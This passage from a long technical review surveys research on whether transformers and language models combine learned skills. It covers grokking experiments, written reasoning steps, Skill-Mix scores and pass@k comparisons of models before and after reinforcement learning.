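The training data included all 40,000 single facts. Wang and colleagues set aside 5% of them and never used these in a two-step example. They built two-step facts from the other 95% and trained the model on some of these. This gave them two tests:

- New combinations of facts that had each appeared in other combinations.
- Combinations of facts that the model had seen only alone.

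The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 updates, but by then its accuracy on the first test had never exceeded 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training it, and after about 50 times as many updates, its accuracy on this test was nearly perfect. Researchers call such late success "grokking". On facts the model had seen only on their own, accuracy stayed at zero even after two million updates.

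How quickly the model succeeded on the first test depended on the number of two-step examples per single fact. With 18 such examples per fact, it scored 96.7% on this test before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities without changing this ratio made no difference. Larger models learned in fewer updates but showed the same pattern.

#### Where the model keeps its facts

To explain this, Wang and colleagues examined the network's internal states with two methods. With the "logit lens", they treated an intermediate state as if it were the final output to see which word it encodes. With causal tracing, they replaced one internal state with the corresponding state from a different question and checked whether the answer changed.

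In the trained model, the lower layers look up the first fact, so that by layer 5 the state at the word "wife" encodes "Michelle". The upper layers then look up Michelle's year of birth. Each layer of a standard transformer has its own parameters, so the upper layers can't use a fact stored in the lower ones and need a second copy. Training creates that copy only if the fact has been the second step of some training example. If Michelle's year of birth appeared in training only as a standalone fact, the model still finds "Michelle", but its upper layers don't store when she was born.

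This account may also explain why success comes so late. With 7.2 two-step examples per usable fact, a model that memorises everything has to store about 314,000 items (40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-step facts). A model that composes needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items. The model memorises first, but training penalises large parameters, which eventually favours the solution that stores fewer items. Consistent with this, success came sooner when the penalty was stronger.

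Wang and colleagues tested the storage explanation by making layers 5 to 8 share parameters with layers 1 to 4, so that both halves had access to the same facts. The model then began to combine facts it had seen only individually, though it took much longer to learn this than to learn the other combinations. This is fairly strong evidence that the obstacle was where the facts were stored.

A task should avoid this problem if neither lookup has to wait for the other. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the model to say which of two people is older. The model can look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers and compare them in the upper ones, so it needs only one copy of each fact. After long training, it also succeeded on people whose ages it had seen only as individual facts, never in comparisons.

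In a harder version, the training data never gave these people's ages, only some comparisons between them and people whose ages were known. The model was then 99.3% accurate at comparing the people with missing ages to each other, against 33.3% for guessing. It had inferred most of the missing ages, although it was not trained to do so.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) questions part of this account. Wang and colleagues believe that the model at first mostly memorises two-step answers without going through the middle entity. The later paper studies a transformer that shares parameters across layers, and reports that on familiar kinds of data the model follows the same path before the late success as after it. Long training therefore seems to fit memorised facts into an existing structure. The paper also finds that either this path or late success can occur without the other. The difference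 in design may explain some of the disagreement, but it would be unwise to treat late success as proof that a model has learned to compose.

### Writing out the middle step

In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment but trained the model to write the middle entity before the answer in each two-step example. The model reached nearly perfect accuracy on new combinations of facts that had appeared in other two-step examples after about 4,000 updates, compared with several hundred thousand without the written step. Accuracy on combinations of facts seen only alone, which had stayed at zero in the earlier experiment, also rose substantially.

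The storage account explains why. Once "Michelle" is part of the text, the model starts its next prediction from the bottom layer with her name as input, so it can look up her year of birth in the lower layers and no longer needs a second copy of that fact. Yao and colleagues found that even a two-layer transformer could learn the task this way.

Yao and colleagues corrupted only the final step of some demonstrations by replacing the answer with a random entity. Performance barely changed as long as fewer than about 20% of the answers were wrong. Corrupting both steps did much more damage, even at error rates of 5% and 10%.

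Yao and colleagues say their test cases use pairs of relations that never occurred together in training. But their appendix says only that they divided the facts into two groups, which doesn't prevent the same pairs of relations from appearing in both training and testing. If the division was random, the 273,600 training examples would include about seven for each of the 40,000 possible pairs. The model would then have seen several examples of "wife, then year of birth", but for other people. In that case, it learned a procedure from examples and applied it to facts it had learned separately. This is still composition in the strict sense, but a new pair of relations would have been a harder test.

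### When written steps fail

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They also trained transformers from scratch to write out their steps, using strings of letters and mainly two operations. One shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Applied in that order, they turn APPL into NCCY and then CCYN.

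Zhao and colleagues trained a model on three of the four ordered pairs that two operations can form, then tested it on the fourth. Its responses were all fully correct on the trained pairs, but only 0.01% were fully correct on the fourth. On that pair, the model always wrote the intermediate string correctly but almost always gave the wrong final answer.

With so few operations, the model can take an easy shortcut. Suppose the missing pair is to change the letters twice. Every training problem that begins with a change of letters then continues with a shift, so a model can ignore the second instruction in these problems without ever making a training error. Zhao and colleagues found that the model continued as it would for the most similar pair it had seen, which fits this explanation. Their experiment shows that a model may take a shortcut when the data allow one, but it provides little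 evidence about cases where each operation has appeared alongside many others, as the relations do in Yao and colleagues' data.

Zhao and colleagues added a third operation, which reverses the string, but each test still involved only two. Accuracy on the missing pair was 6.7% in one case and 9.2% in another. The model quickly mastered the missing type after further training on about 0.015% of the available examples, since a few examples are enough to make the shortcut fail. For four-letter strings that would be roughly 70 examples, not far from the 32 that mostly repaired "jump" in SCAN.

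The length results have a similar weakness. A model trained only on four-letter strings got every three-letter and five-letter string wrong, often because it added or dropped letters to make four, but it had seen no evidence in training that length could vary. When Zhao and colleagues grouped and cut the training text so that effective lengths differed, performance on other lengths improved. Models trained only on problems with a fixed number of steps also failed when the number changed, even to fewer steps. A model trained only on pairs of operations may have learned just the pair, so it's hard to say that it learned each operation as a separate skill and then failed to combine them.

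Zhao and colleagues tested changes of format by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing parts of the question. Accuracy fell steadily as they made more changes. Some of these changes alter more than the format. For example, if a letter is deleted from APPL, the model can't recover the original string.

The paper also offers a theorem. With a training error of R, a maximum possible loss of B, and a distance Δ between the training and test distributions, the expected test error is at most

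R + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training data grow

Here Δ runs from 0 to 1. If the test contains only a combination absent from training, the training and test distributions don't overlap and Δ is 1. The theorem then allows an error of 2B, which is more than the largest possible loss, so it holds whether the model succeeds or fails. It therefore doesn't explain why Zhao and colleagues' models failed on the missing pair.

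### When the parts are still being learned

A model may also fail on a combination because it hasn't yet fully learned the parts. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) studies this in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The researchers trained the models on simple artificial images with known concepts and tested them on combinations missing from the training set. The models first memorised the training images, then succeeded on combinations close to those images, and later on more distant ones. The paper claims the first perfect compositional generalisation on an artificial vision problem.

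The model's success rate on a combination followed the product of its success rates on the parts. If a model has to get an image's shape, colour and size right, and manages each one half the time, independently, it gets all three right only 12.5% of the time. At 90% each, the figure is 73%, and at 99% it is 97%. Steady progress on the parts can therefore look like a sudden new ability, and the paper suggests this may partly explain abrupt gains in larger generative models.

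But the product rule doesn't account for the failures above. Wang and colleagues' model had learned more than 99% of the single facts, so it should have scored about 98% on two-step facts. It scored zero when the two-step facts combined single facts it had seen only alone. The networks tested on SCAN had also learned "jump" itself very well. More training on the parts is therefore unlikely to fix failures like these.

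### From small models to large ones

A success in a small model refutes the claim that networks of that type can't compose. A failure is harder to interpret because it may depend on the training data or on one design feature. For example, networks failed on "jump" in 2017, but a different training method nearly solved it in 2023. The failure on two-step facts disappeared when the model could write out a step, and became less severe when layers shared parameters.

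A large language model's training data should often make composition easier than these artificial sets do. Common words and skills appear on the web in thousands of contexts, so few appear only in isolation, as "jump" did in SCAN. A pretrained model has also learned that verbs behave alike, which the SCAN networks had no way to learn. But rare facts may well appear only once, on their own, and nobody knows ordinary text's ratio of combined to single facts, a ratio that mattered so much in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

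Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on their letter puzzles. Both were perfect on the trained pairs, but on pairs left out of training, Llama got only 8.5% right and Qwen 0.01%. So pretraining doesn't protect a model from learning a shortcut in its fine-tuning data, which matters to anyone who fine-tunes a model on a narrow task. The result leaves open how well the same models combine skills from their original training. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how far a test lies from pretraining data they can't see.

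Skills in these artificial tasks are also clearly defined, each being a single fact or an operation on letters. Yao and colleagues concede that the simple skills behind real tasks are much harder to identify, so a score of 0% or 100% on an artificial task can't be assumed to apply to a large model.

Wang and colleagues' explanation of why models fail can be tested, because it predicts which cases will be hard. If they are right, a model that answers immediately should be able to use a fact it has seen only on its own as the first step of a chain, but not as the second. They note that earlier work on large language models found a similar imbalance, with substantial evidence that the models performed the first step internally but not the second.

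## Tests of pretrained language models

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that large language models often retrieve the middle entity but then don't use it in their higher layers, the same imbalance that Wang and colleagues noted. This fits the storage explanation but doesn't prove it.

Researchers usually can't show that a combination of two skills was missing from web text, but they can test whether a model has each skill on its own and then whether it can answer questions that need both.

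### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues measured the gap with questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick used 18 tasks in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*. One task asks for the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, and another adds 100 to a number and doubles the result. The models saw ten worked examples and then had to answer immediately, except for o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which could first write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning. These two are reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

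The table gives the gap as a share of the examples where the model got every step right. It covers four of the tasks, with 100 examples each.

| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31% |
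| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 18% |

Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns, and the gap didn't shrink between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter version. Reasoning reduced the gap without closing it. R1 tends to write at length, so it may have missed some questions because of the token limit. Models fail in similar ways on questions that mix languages. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that models got up to 18% of two-step questions wrong after answering both parts correctly.

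Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked at how a small Llama 3 model reached its correct answers. When it translated a word's opposite into Spanish, its middle layers first encoded the opposite in English. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director. The model apparently went straight from film to year, perhaps because its representation of a film already reflects the film's era. The model was only slightly more accurate on tasks where it showed the middle step more often. So a correct answer to a two-step question is weak evidence that the model took two steps. Their method of reading the model's internal states might have missed a director encoded in an unusual way, but a second method gave similar results.

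### From pictures to text

The same kind of comparison works for models that take both images and text. In *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities*, Ontalvilla, Ormazabal and Azkune (2025) turned written problems into images and asked open models to solve them. They then split the job into two calls to the same model, which first copied out the text in the image and then solved the problem from its own copy. Any improvement must come from the split, because the model had the same skills in both cases.

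Accuracy rose from 18.9% to 41.1% for LLaVA 1.6 with 13 billion parameters and from 55.4% to 74.5% for Llama 3.2. The largest Qwen2.5-VL model gained only 0.4 percentage points. The prompts all asked for step-by-step reasoning, so this instruction alone wasn't enough for the weaker models.

The result for Qwen's model doesn't show that it had learned to compose, because its training data included invoices, forms and tables, which gave it practice in reasoning about text in images. It still did better at counting objects in photographs when that task was split. Because training data can include such practice, Ontalvilla and colleagues tested only models whose training is documented. They take the result as a warning that a model may have already practised a combination that appears new.

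Failure at a combined task can also come from one of its parts. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) gave models the same multiplication problems in text, images and audio. The models were over 99% accurate at perceiving the numbers, but their accuracy at multiplication fell sharply as the arithmetic got longer, often to nearly zero. The main problem was the calculation, which is itself a chain of small steps.

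### *Faith and Fate*

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) used three tasks to argue that transformers don't really compose. The first was long multiplication. The second was the logic grid puzzle, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and owns which pet. In the third, the model had to pick numbers from a row to make the largest possible sum without picking two neighbours.

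GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy on every task tested fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. Too little training on such problems might have explained this, so Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, nearly every possible problem up to a certain size. It became almost perfect on unseen problems of the same sizes but did badly on larger ones. Adding the written steps to the training examples did not change this pattern. Smaller models had succeeded late in training, so the researchers also trained far past the point where accuracy levelled off, spending $50,000 on one run, but the pattern stayed the same.

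To explain the failures, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph in which every number is linked to the numbers that produced it. To multiply 49 by 7, for example, one works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then works out 7 × 4 = 28 and adds the 6 to get 34, for an answer of 343. The 34 and the steps that lead to it form one fragment of the calculation. The researchers counted how often such fragments of the test problems had appeared in the training problems. Fragments of problems the model got right had appeared significantly more often than fragments of problems it got wrong. They concluded that the model matches fragments of calculations it has seen, without learning the general procedure.

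The written steps partly supported this view. On four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size missing from training, 82.3% of the correct answers followed steps that contained at least one mistake, so the model must have reached those answers some other way. It had also learned shortcuts, such as working out the last digit of a product from the last digits of the two numbers, which is always correct but gives only part of the answer.

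The fragment count is less conclusive than it looks. Common fragments may be easier, for example because they involve many zeros. A model that really composed would probably also be more reliable when it had practised larger parts of a calculation, just as people are. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't inspect the model's internal states and had the budget for only limited training. Their strongest evidence is the failure on larger problems, which is a failure of length generalisation in one model under one kind of training.

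### What later models score

Some reasoning models have done much better on multiplication. *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (2025) had models multiply ten pairs of five-digit numbers, three times each. OpenAI's o1 got all 30 right. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, got 28, while its reasoning counterpart R1 got only 4. Ten problems are too few to rank models, but o1's perfect score on five-digit numbers is far above GPT-4's 59% on three-digit ones.

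A larger difference appears within a single model when the amount of reasoning changes. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 97.8% of its multiplication problems right with maximal reasoning and 14.2% with minimal reasoning. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 42.2% and 20.6%. Dziri and colleagues supported their experiments with a proof that errors compound, but the proof depends on the assumption that a model rarely recovers from a mistake, which doesn't fit a model that checks its work.

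Scores on logic puzzles show the same improvement but remain further from perfect. o1 solved 81% of the thousand puzzles in *ZebraLogic* (2025) and 42.5% of the largest ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model without a long chain of thought, solved 36.2% of all the puzzles and 1% of the largest. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) added irrelevant clues, and o3-mini, another reasoning model, solved 42% of puzzles with a four-by-five grid. These models are now several generations old, so their scores probably understate what current systems can do.

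The newer scores refute the broad claim that transformers can't carry out such procedures reliably. They don't overturn the result of the fine-tuning experiment, because outsiders don't know how much long multiplication o1 and GPT-5 were trained on. Models may have become better at generalising to longer problems, or their training data may now include those problems.

Arithmetic in an unfamiliar base can help show whether a model has learned a general procedure or relies on familiar fragments. Column multiplication works the same way in base 7 as in base 10, but the times tables differ. For example, 3 × 4 is written 15, meaning one seven and five ones. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* tested addition and multiplication in both bases, with 32 attempts at each problem. The models solved every base-10 addition problem and left the most problems unsolved in base-7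 multiplication. A 7-billion-parameter version of R1 left 6% of these problems unsolved with three-digit numbers and 74% with four-digit numbers. This suggests that, in small models at least, the procedure still depends on familiar material. But the individual steps are also less familiar in base 7, so some of these failures may come from errors in the steps rather than in combining them.

### Skill-Mix

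Skill-Mix, a test by Yu and colleagues, chooses skills at random to produce combinations that probably don't appear in any existing text, unlike the fixed procedure for arithmetic, which appears in many textbooks. Each prompt includes k skills from a list of 101, such as "metaphor" or "red herring", and one of 100 topics, such as sewing. It also gives a definition and an example of each skill. The model must write a short text on the topic that shows all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences, and may revise its answer once.

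A second language model grades the text. It gives one point for each skill, one for staying on the topic, one for making sense and one for length. A text gets full marks only if it earns all k + 3 points. The table shows how often this happened, with GPT-4 as the grader:

| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, harshest version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
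| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

The strictest version excludes 17 skills common on the web and gives no credit for a skill whose name appears in the text. Models had three tries at each combination and only the best counted, so these figures are closer to pass@3 than to the success rate of a single attempt.

Yu and colleagues used the harshest version to argue that GPT-4 had gone beyond its training data. They estimated that an average skill occurs in at most 1.44% of text pieces and an average topic in at most 0.22%, in a corpus of at most 50 billion pieces. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of pieces with five particular skills and one particular topic is at most

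0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07

At most about 7% of the combinations can have occurred in the corpus, but GPT-4 succeeded on 12%. Even if it had seen and succeeded on every combination in the corpus, more than a third of its successes would still be on combinations that don't occur there. For six skills, the estimate is 0.1% and the success rate is 8%.

The result for five skills is fragile. GPT-4's training data are secret, so Yu and colleagues based their estimate on a public corpus. A later paper from the same group put the estimate at 11% for a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, which is only one percentage point below GPT-4's score, and GPT-4's corpus may be larger still. The margin is much wider for six skills. The estimate for the 2-trillion-token corpus is only about 0.16%, so skills would have to occur together about 50 times more often than the calculation assumes to account for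 GPT-4's score.

The six-skill result is probably based on very few texts. If Yu and colleagues simply dropped the combinations with common skills from their original 100, as their description suggests, only about 32 were left, and an 8% success rate would mean two or three successes.

### Grading and chaining

GPT-4 graded its own texts, so favouritism could have inflated its scores. Yu and colleagues noticed that model graders give higher marks to models from their own family, and that LLaMA-2 does this more than GPT-4. They also had LLaMA-2-70B grade GPT-4's texts. At k = 6 it gave full marks to 27% of them, close to the 29% that GPT-4 gave itself, so favouritism probably doesn't explain GPT-4's lead. The scores of weaker models depend much more on the grader. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, for example, scored 2% at k = 3 when GPT-4 graded it and 47% when it graded itself. Human graders wouldn't easily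 settle the matter, because the grades given by five language researchers differed from each other more than their average differed from GPT-4's grades.

It is harder to determine what sort of combination the test requires. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a passage about duelling that used a metaphor, everyday physics, a statistical syllogism and self-serving bias. The duellist boasts that the fight is a dance with steel (metaphor) and that his victory is as certain as the fall of an object (physics). He says that he is nimble because most renowned duellists are (statistical syllogism), and that only uneven ground could make him lose (self-serving bias).

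The skills fit together well, and the sentence limit means that at least two of them have to share a sentence. But deleting the excuse about the ground would leave the other three skills intact, so this is composition only in the looser sense. Success on Skill-Mix doesn't predict success on tasks of the form f(g(x)). For example, in 2023 GPT-4 could often combine five skills in a paragraph but got 40% of three-digit multiplications wrong.

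### Learning to combine from examples

If a model is bad at Skill-Mix, it may lack the skills, or it may have them but not know how to fit them together. Zhao and colleagues (the group that published *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* in 2024, not the one behind the letter puzzles) tried to separate the two. They divided the list into 53 literary and rhetorical skills for training and 48 others, such as logic and reasoning about other people's minds, for testing. GPT-4 wrote the training texts, and only those with full marks were kept, about 14,000 in all. The texts combined at most three skills, all from the training group. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned two smaller models and asked them to combine skills from the test group:

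| Test-group skills per text | LLaMA-2 13B, before → after | Mistral 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% → 78% | 48% → 86% |
| 3 | 4% → 37% | 8% → 49% |
| 4 | 1% → 9% | 1% → 26% |
| 5 | 0% → 2% | 1% → 13% |

Fine-tuning made the models better at combining kinds of skills they had not practised combining, and at combining more skills than any fine-tuning text contained. Zhao and colleagues call this ability a "meta-skill". To make sure that the models knew the test-group skills, they included texts that showed each one alone. Training only on such single-skill texts left LLaMA at 5% for three skills, so practice with individual skills explains little of its improvement. It explains more of Mistral's improvement, since single-skill texts alone raised that model's score from 8% to 20%.

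Because GPT-4 had written the training texts, Zhao and colleagues repeated the grading with Claude 3 Opus. Claude gave higher marks, but the fine-tuned model still did much better under both graders. On texts meant to combine three skills from the whole list, GPT-4 gave full marks to 33% of the fine-tuned LLaMA's texts and Claude to 57%. Both gave full marks to 29%.

The experiment controls fine-tuning but not pretraining. Both models were pretrained on a large part of the web, where people combine logic and common sense all the time, and fine-tuning may have taught them mainly how to fit familiar combinations into a few sentences. With common skills removed, the fine-tuned models got full marks for only 3% of five-skill texts, well below the 11% that Zhao and colleagues would need to claim novelty by counting. They also caution that all these skills are "near relatives". The study does establish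 that a model's poor score on combinations can understate what it could do after a little training, which matters for interpreting every failure reported in this kind of test.

### Skills learned from the prompt

Another way to control what a model knows is to teach it something new in the prompt. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models on made-up notation for simple operations. An asterisk before two words meant "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them meant "swap the words". The models saw examples of each operation and a few examples of both together, then had to apply both to new words. With both symbols, "Rich Humble" becomes "Proud Poor".

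Adding examples of the combined task to the prompt helped, but adding examples of the single operations usually made the models worse at combining them. When Llama 13B saw 30 examples of each operation instead of 2, its average accuracy fell by 7.5%. The models often carried out only one operation, as if the question were another example of a single task, and they did this more often when the prompt contained more single-operation examples.

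The problem remained when the combined examples included the intermediate result. One model had learned both operations but misapplied them. Given "Grow Respect", it correctly wrote the opposites, "Shrink Disrespect", but then took the opposites again while swapping the words and ended with "Respect Grow".

Liu and colleagues therefore rewrote every example in a fixed layout of numbered steps, with question marks where a single-operation example had no content. The layout showed the models which part of the chain each example illustrated. Accuracy for Llama 2 70B rose to 87%, from 81% without written steps and 78% with ordinary ones. The newer Llama 3.3 70B reached 92% with ordinary written steps and gained nothing from the new layout. The weakness may therefore be fading as models improve, and Liu and colleagues didn't test any of the strongest models of the time. The prompts were also rather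 confusing, because the examples were shuffled and the symbols weren't explained. The result is better evidence that models fail to recognise a combined task than that they can't perform one.

### Skills learned separately

In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) came closer to testing a model on skills that had never appeared together in its training. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on seven operations on strings of digits, such as sorting or reversing them, and then froze its parameters. To teach it a new operation, they added "skill tokens" to its vocabulary. These are 20 lists of numbers that take the place of words in the prompt, and training adjusts only these numbers. The operations form a chain in which each works on the previous one's output.

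The model learned two new operations this way, in separate training runs. One shifts the digits to the right, and the other turns odd digits into 0 and even digits into 1. When both sets of tokens appeared in one prompt, the model could often chain the two operations, even though no training example contained both. It chained them much more reliably than when it learned the operations from up to 200 examples in the prompt.

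The model was better at combining a new operation with others if it had practised that operation in chains. Berthon and colleagues left one old operation out of each training run and then tested it together with the new one. Accuracy was 36% when the training examples had shown the odd-even operation only by itself, and 85% when they had shown it in chains of up to three operations. For the digit shift, accuracy rose from 46% to 72%. SCAN networks also had trouble combining "jump" with other commands after learning it only by itself. Increasing capacity to many more than 20 vectors per skill made the model worse at new combinations, though it still did almost perfectly on those it had practised. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adjusts the model itself through a small set of added parameters, also mastered the practised combinations but did worst on new ones.

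Berthon and colleagues repeated the test on Skill-Mix with two kinds of logical argument, modus ponens and the statistical syllogism. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters learned a separate set of tokens for each, and with both sets in the prompt it usually used both arguments in one text. However, the test had only 50 requests, GPT-5 both wrote the training texts and graded the results, and both arguments surely appeared in the model's pretraining data. The digit experiment is more convincing because the researchers controlled the new operations and their combinations.

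## Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning

Berthon and colleagues trained their model on examples with correct answers, whereas in RL a model gets only scores for its own attempts. RL might teach a model to combine skills in ways it couldn't before, or it might only make answers the model already gave occasionally more frequent. One way to find out is to sample many answers from the same model before and after RL.

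### What pass@k measures

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy on a single attempt, while pass@256 counts a problem as solved if 256 attempts include at least one correct answer. To estimate pass@k for one problem, researchers usually sample n answers, with n at least as large as k, and count the correct ones (c). The estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. The average over all problems is the model's pass@k.

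This average can fall while ordinary accuracy rises. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each of them 1% of the time. Its chance of solving a given problem at least once in 256 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. RL then raises the success rate to 40% on one problem and drops it to zero on the other.

| | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
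| Before RL | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| After RL | 40% | 0% | 20% | 50% |

The trained model is twenty times as accurate on a single attempt, but it can solve only one of the two problems. The base model overtakes it when both models get 69 attempts.

### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossings in real models. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B, several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and RL-trained versions of these models released by other teams. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem on six benchmarks. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures, but those starting models had already been instruction-tuned.

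The RL-trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

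Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B themselves with GRPO, a common RL algorithm, and tested it on competition problems held out from training:

| Training updates | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The loss is small at first and grows with training, but it doesn't occur in every case. In the paper's comparison of six RL algorithms after a short run, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts on MATH500, another benchmark (96.4–97.4%, against 96.2%).

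To check whether RL had produced new kinds of solution, they measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each token of a text. The RL-trained model's answers had perplexities under the base model as low as those of the base model's own more typical answers. They concluded that the base model could already have written such answers. But the test covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model, and because perplexity averages over hundreds of tokens, it can be low even if one step that made the solution work was improbable.

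Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, made a cleaner comparison by training one base model on the same dataset with RL and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning. On Minerva, RL scored higher on a single attempt (41%, against 36% for fine-tuning). At 256 attempts, fine-tuning reached 67%, the base model 63% and RL 55%. Unlike a pass/fail score, a written solution can show a model steps that it would hardly ever take by itself.

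GRPO samples a group of answers to one problem and makes each answer more or less likely according to how its score compares with the group's average. If every answer fails, every score equals the average and the problem has no effect on training. With eight answers per group, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time yields at least one success in about 8% of groups. If the model solves it 0.01% of the time, only about 0.08% of groups include a success. Problems this hard therefore contribute almost nothing to training, though the model can still improve on them through what it learns from easier ones.

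### Longer training

ProRL, a 2025 method from a group that included Nvidia researchers, was meant to show that RL needs to run for longer. The group took a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and trained it for much longer than usual, with several measures to keep its answers varied. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL extended what the model could do on tasks where the base model was weak, specifically two-dimensional puzzles made of letters.

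Wu and colleagues, a team of eight that included four people who had worked on ProRL, then tested the released models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. On three puzzle types, an RL-trained model kept its lead over the base model up to the largest number of attempts. On a hard graph-colouring task, it got 96% right on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% at 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting legs, it scored 28% on the first attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but at 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the base model scored 40%.

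Of 3,404 questions, the base model solved 2,563 and missed 841. The second ProRL model failed on 175 of the questions the base model had solved (about 6.8%) and solved 48 of those the base model had missed (about 5.7%). The losses outnumber the gains mainly because the base model had solved about three times as many questions as it missed. Some of the changes in both directions must be due to chance, because a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts could easily miss it if the test were repeated. The results support ProRL's claim that longer RL can add solutions on some tasks, but they don't show that it expands the overall range of problems a model can solve.

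### Problems the base model never solved

A more direct test starts with problems that the base model always fails. Sun and colleagues built the DELTA benchmark to do this, using the same classification of new problems as OMEGA, which Yiyou Sun also led. One part is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model must write a small program whose steps remove a colour from the front of the tape or add one to the end, then route the robot onward. The researchers invented both the notation and the puzzles, so neither can have been in the pretraining data.

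The researchers chose a family of puzzles in which the program must accept any tape that contains a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue. Qwen3 4B, the model they trained, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. A model could fail 128 times on a single puzzle and still have a true success rate of about 2% on it. But if Qwen3 4B failed every attempt on all 100 test puzzles, its average success rate was probably below one in 4,000.

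Ordinary pass/fail RL produced no improvement, as expected from the update rule. Sun and colleagues therefore first scored each program by the share of test cases it passed. Progress soon stalled with under 1% of programs fully correct, but the model now succeeded occasionally. They then switched back to pass/fail scoring. Performance seemed to change little for about 450 more updates, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

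This is good evidence against the strong claim that RL can't take a model past what it could already sample in practice, because nobody showed the model a solution. However, the partial scores supplied information that pass/fail scores lack, and they don't always help. On a harder family of puzzles, the model never produced a fully correct program even with partial scores. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial scores only if those puzzles resembled the target. Pattern-matching puzzles led to near mastery, but equally difficult puzzles about reading colours as numbers did not.

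It is less clear how general the new ability was. The training and test puzzles differed mainly in the pattern to find, so the model may have discovered one program template that fits them all. Sun and colleagues also compare the game's logic to finite-state machines, a textbook topic, so RL may have taught the model to express a familiar idea in an unfamiliar notation, which would still be a useful combination of skills.

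DELTA also tests combinations directly, by having the model write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. After RL training on separate skills, such as simulating a rotating box, a moving box or gravity, the model solved 60–70% of problems that combined them in new pairs, up from nearly zero. The researchers suggest that code is easy to combine because one can merge the parts of two simulations. On problems with a qualitatively new kind of motion, such as a perfectly repeating path, the model stayed near zero. They didn't report how often the base model would have solved the combined problems in hundreds of attempts, so the result shows a large gain in reliability but doesn't establish whether the combinations were new to the model. Yuan and colleagues, who taught a model invented functions, also dispute that RL only sharpens existing abilities.

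### A little help from a stronger model

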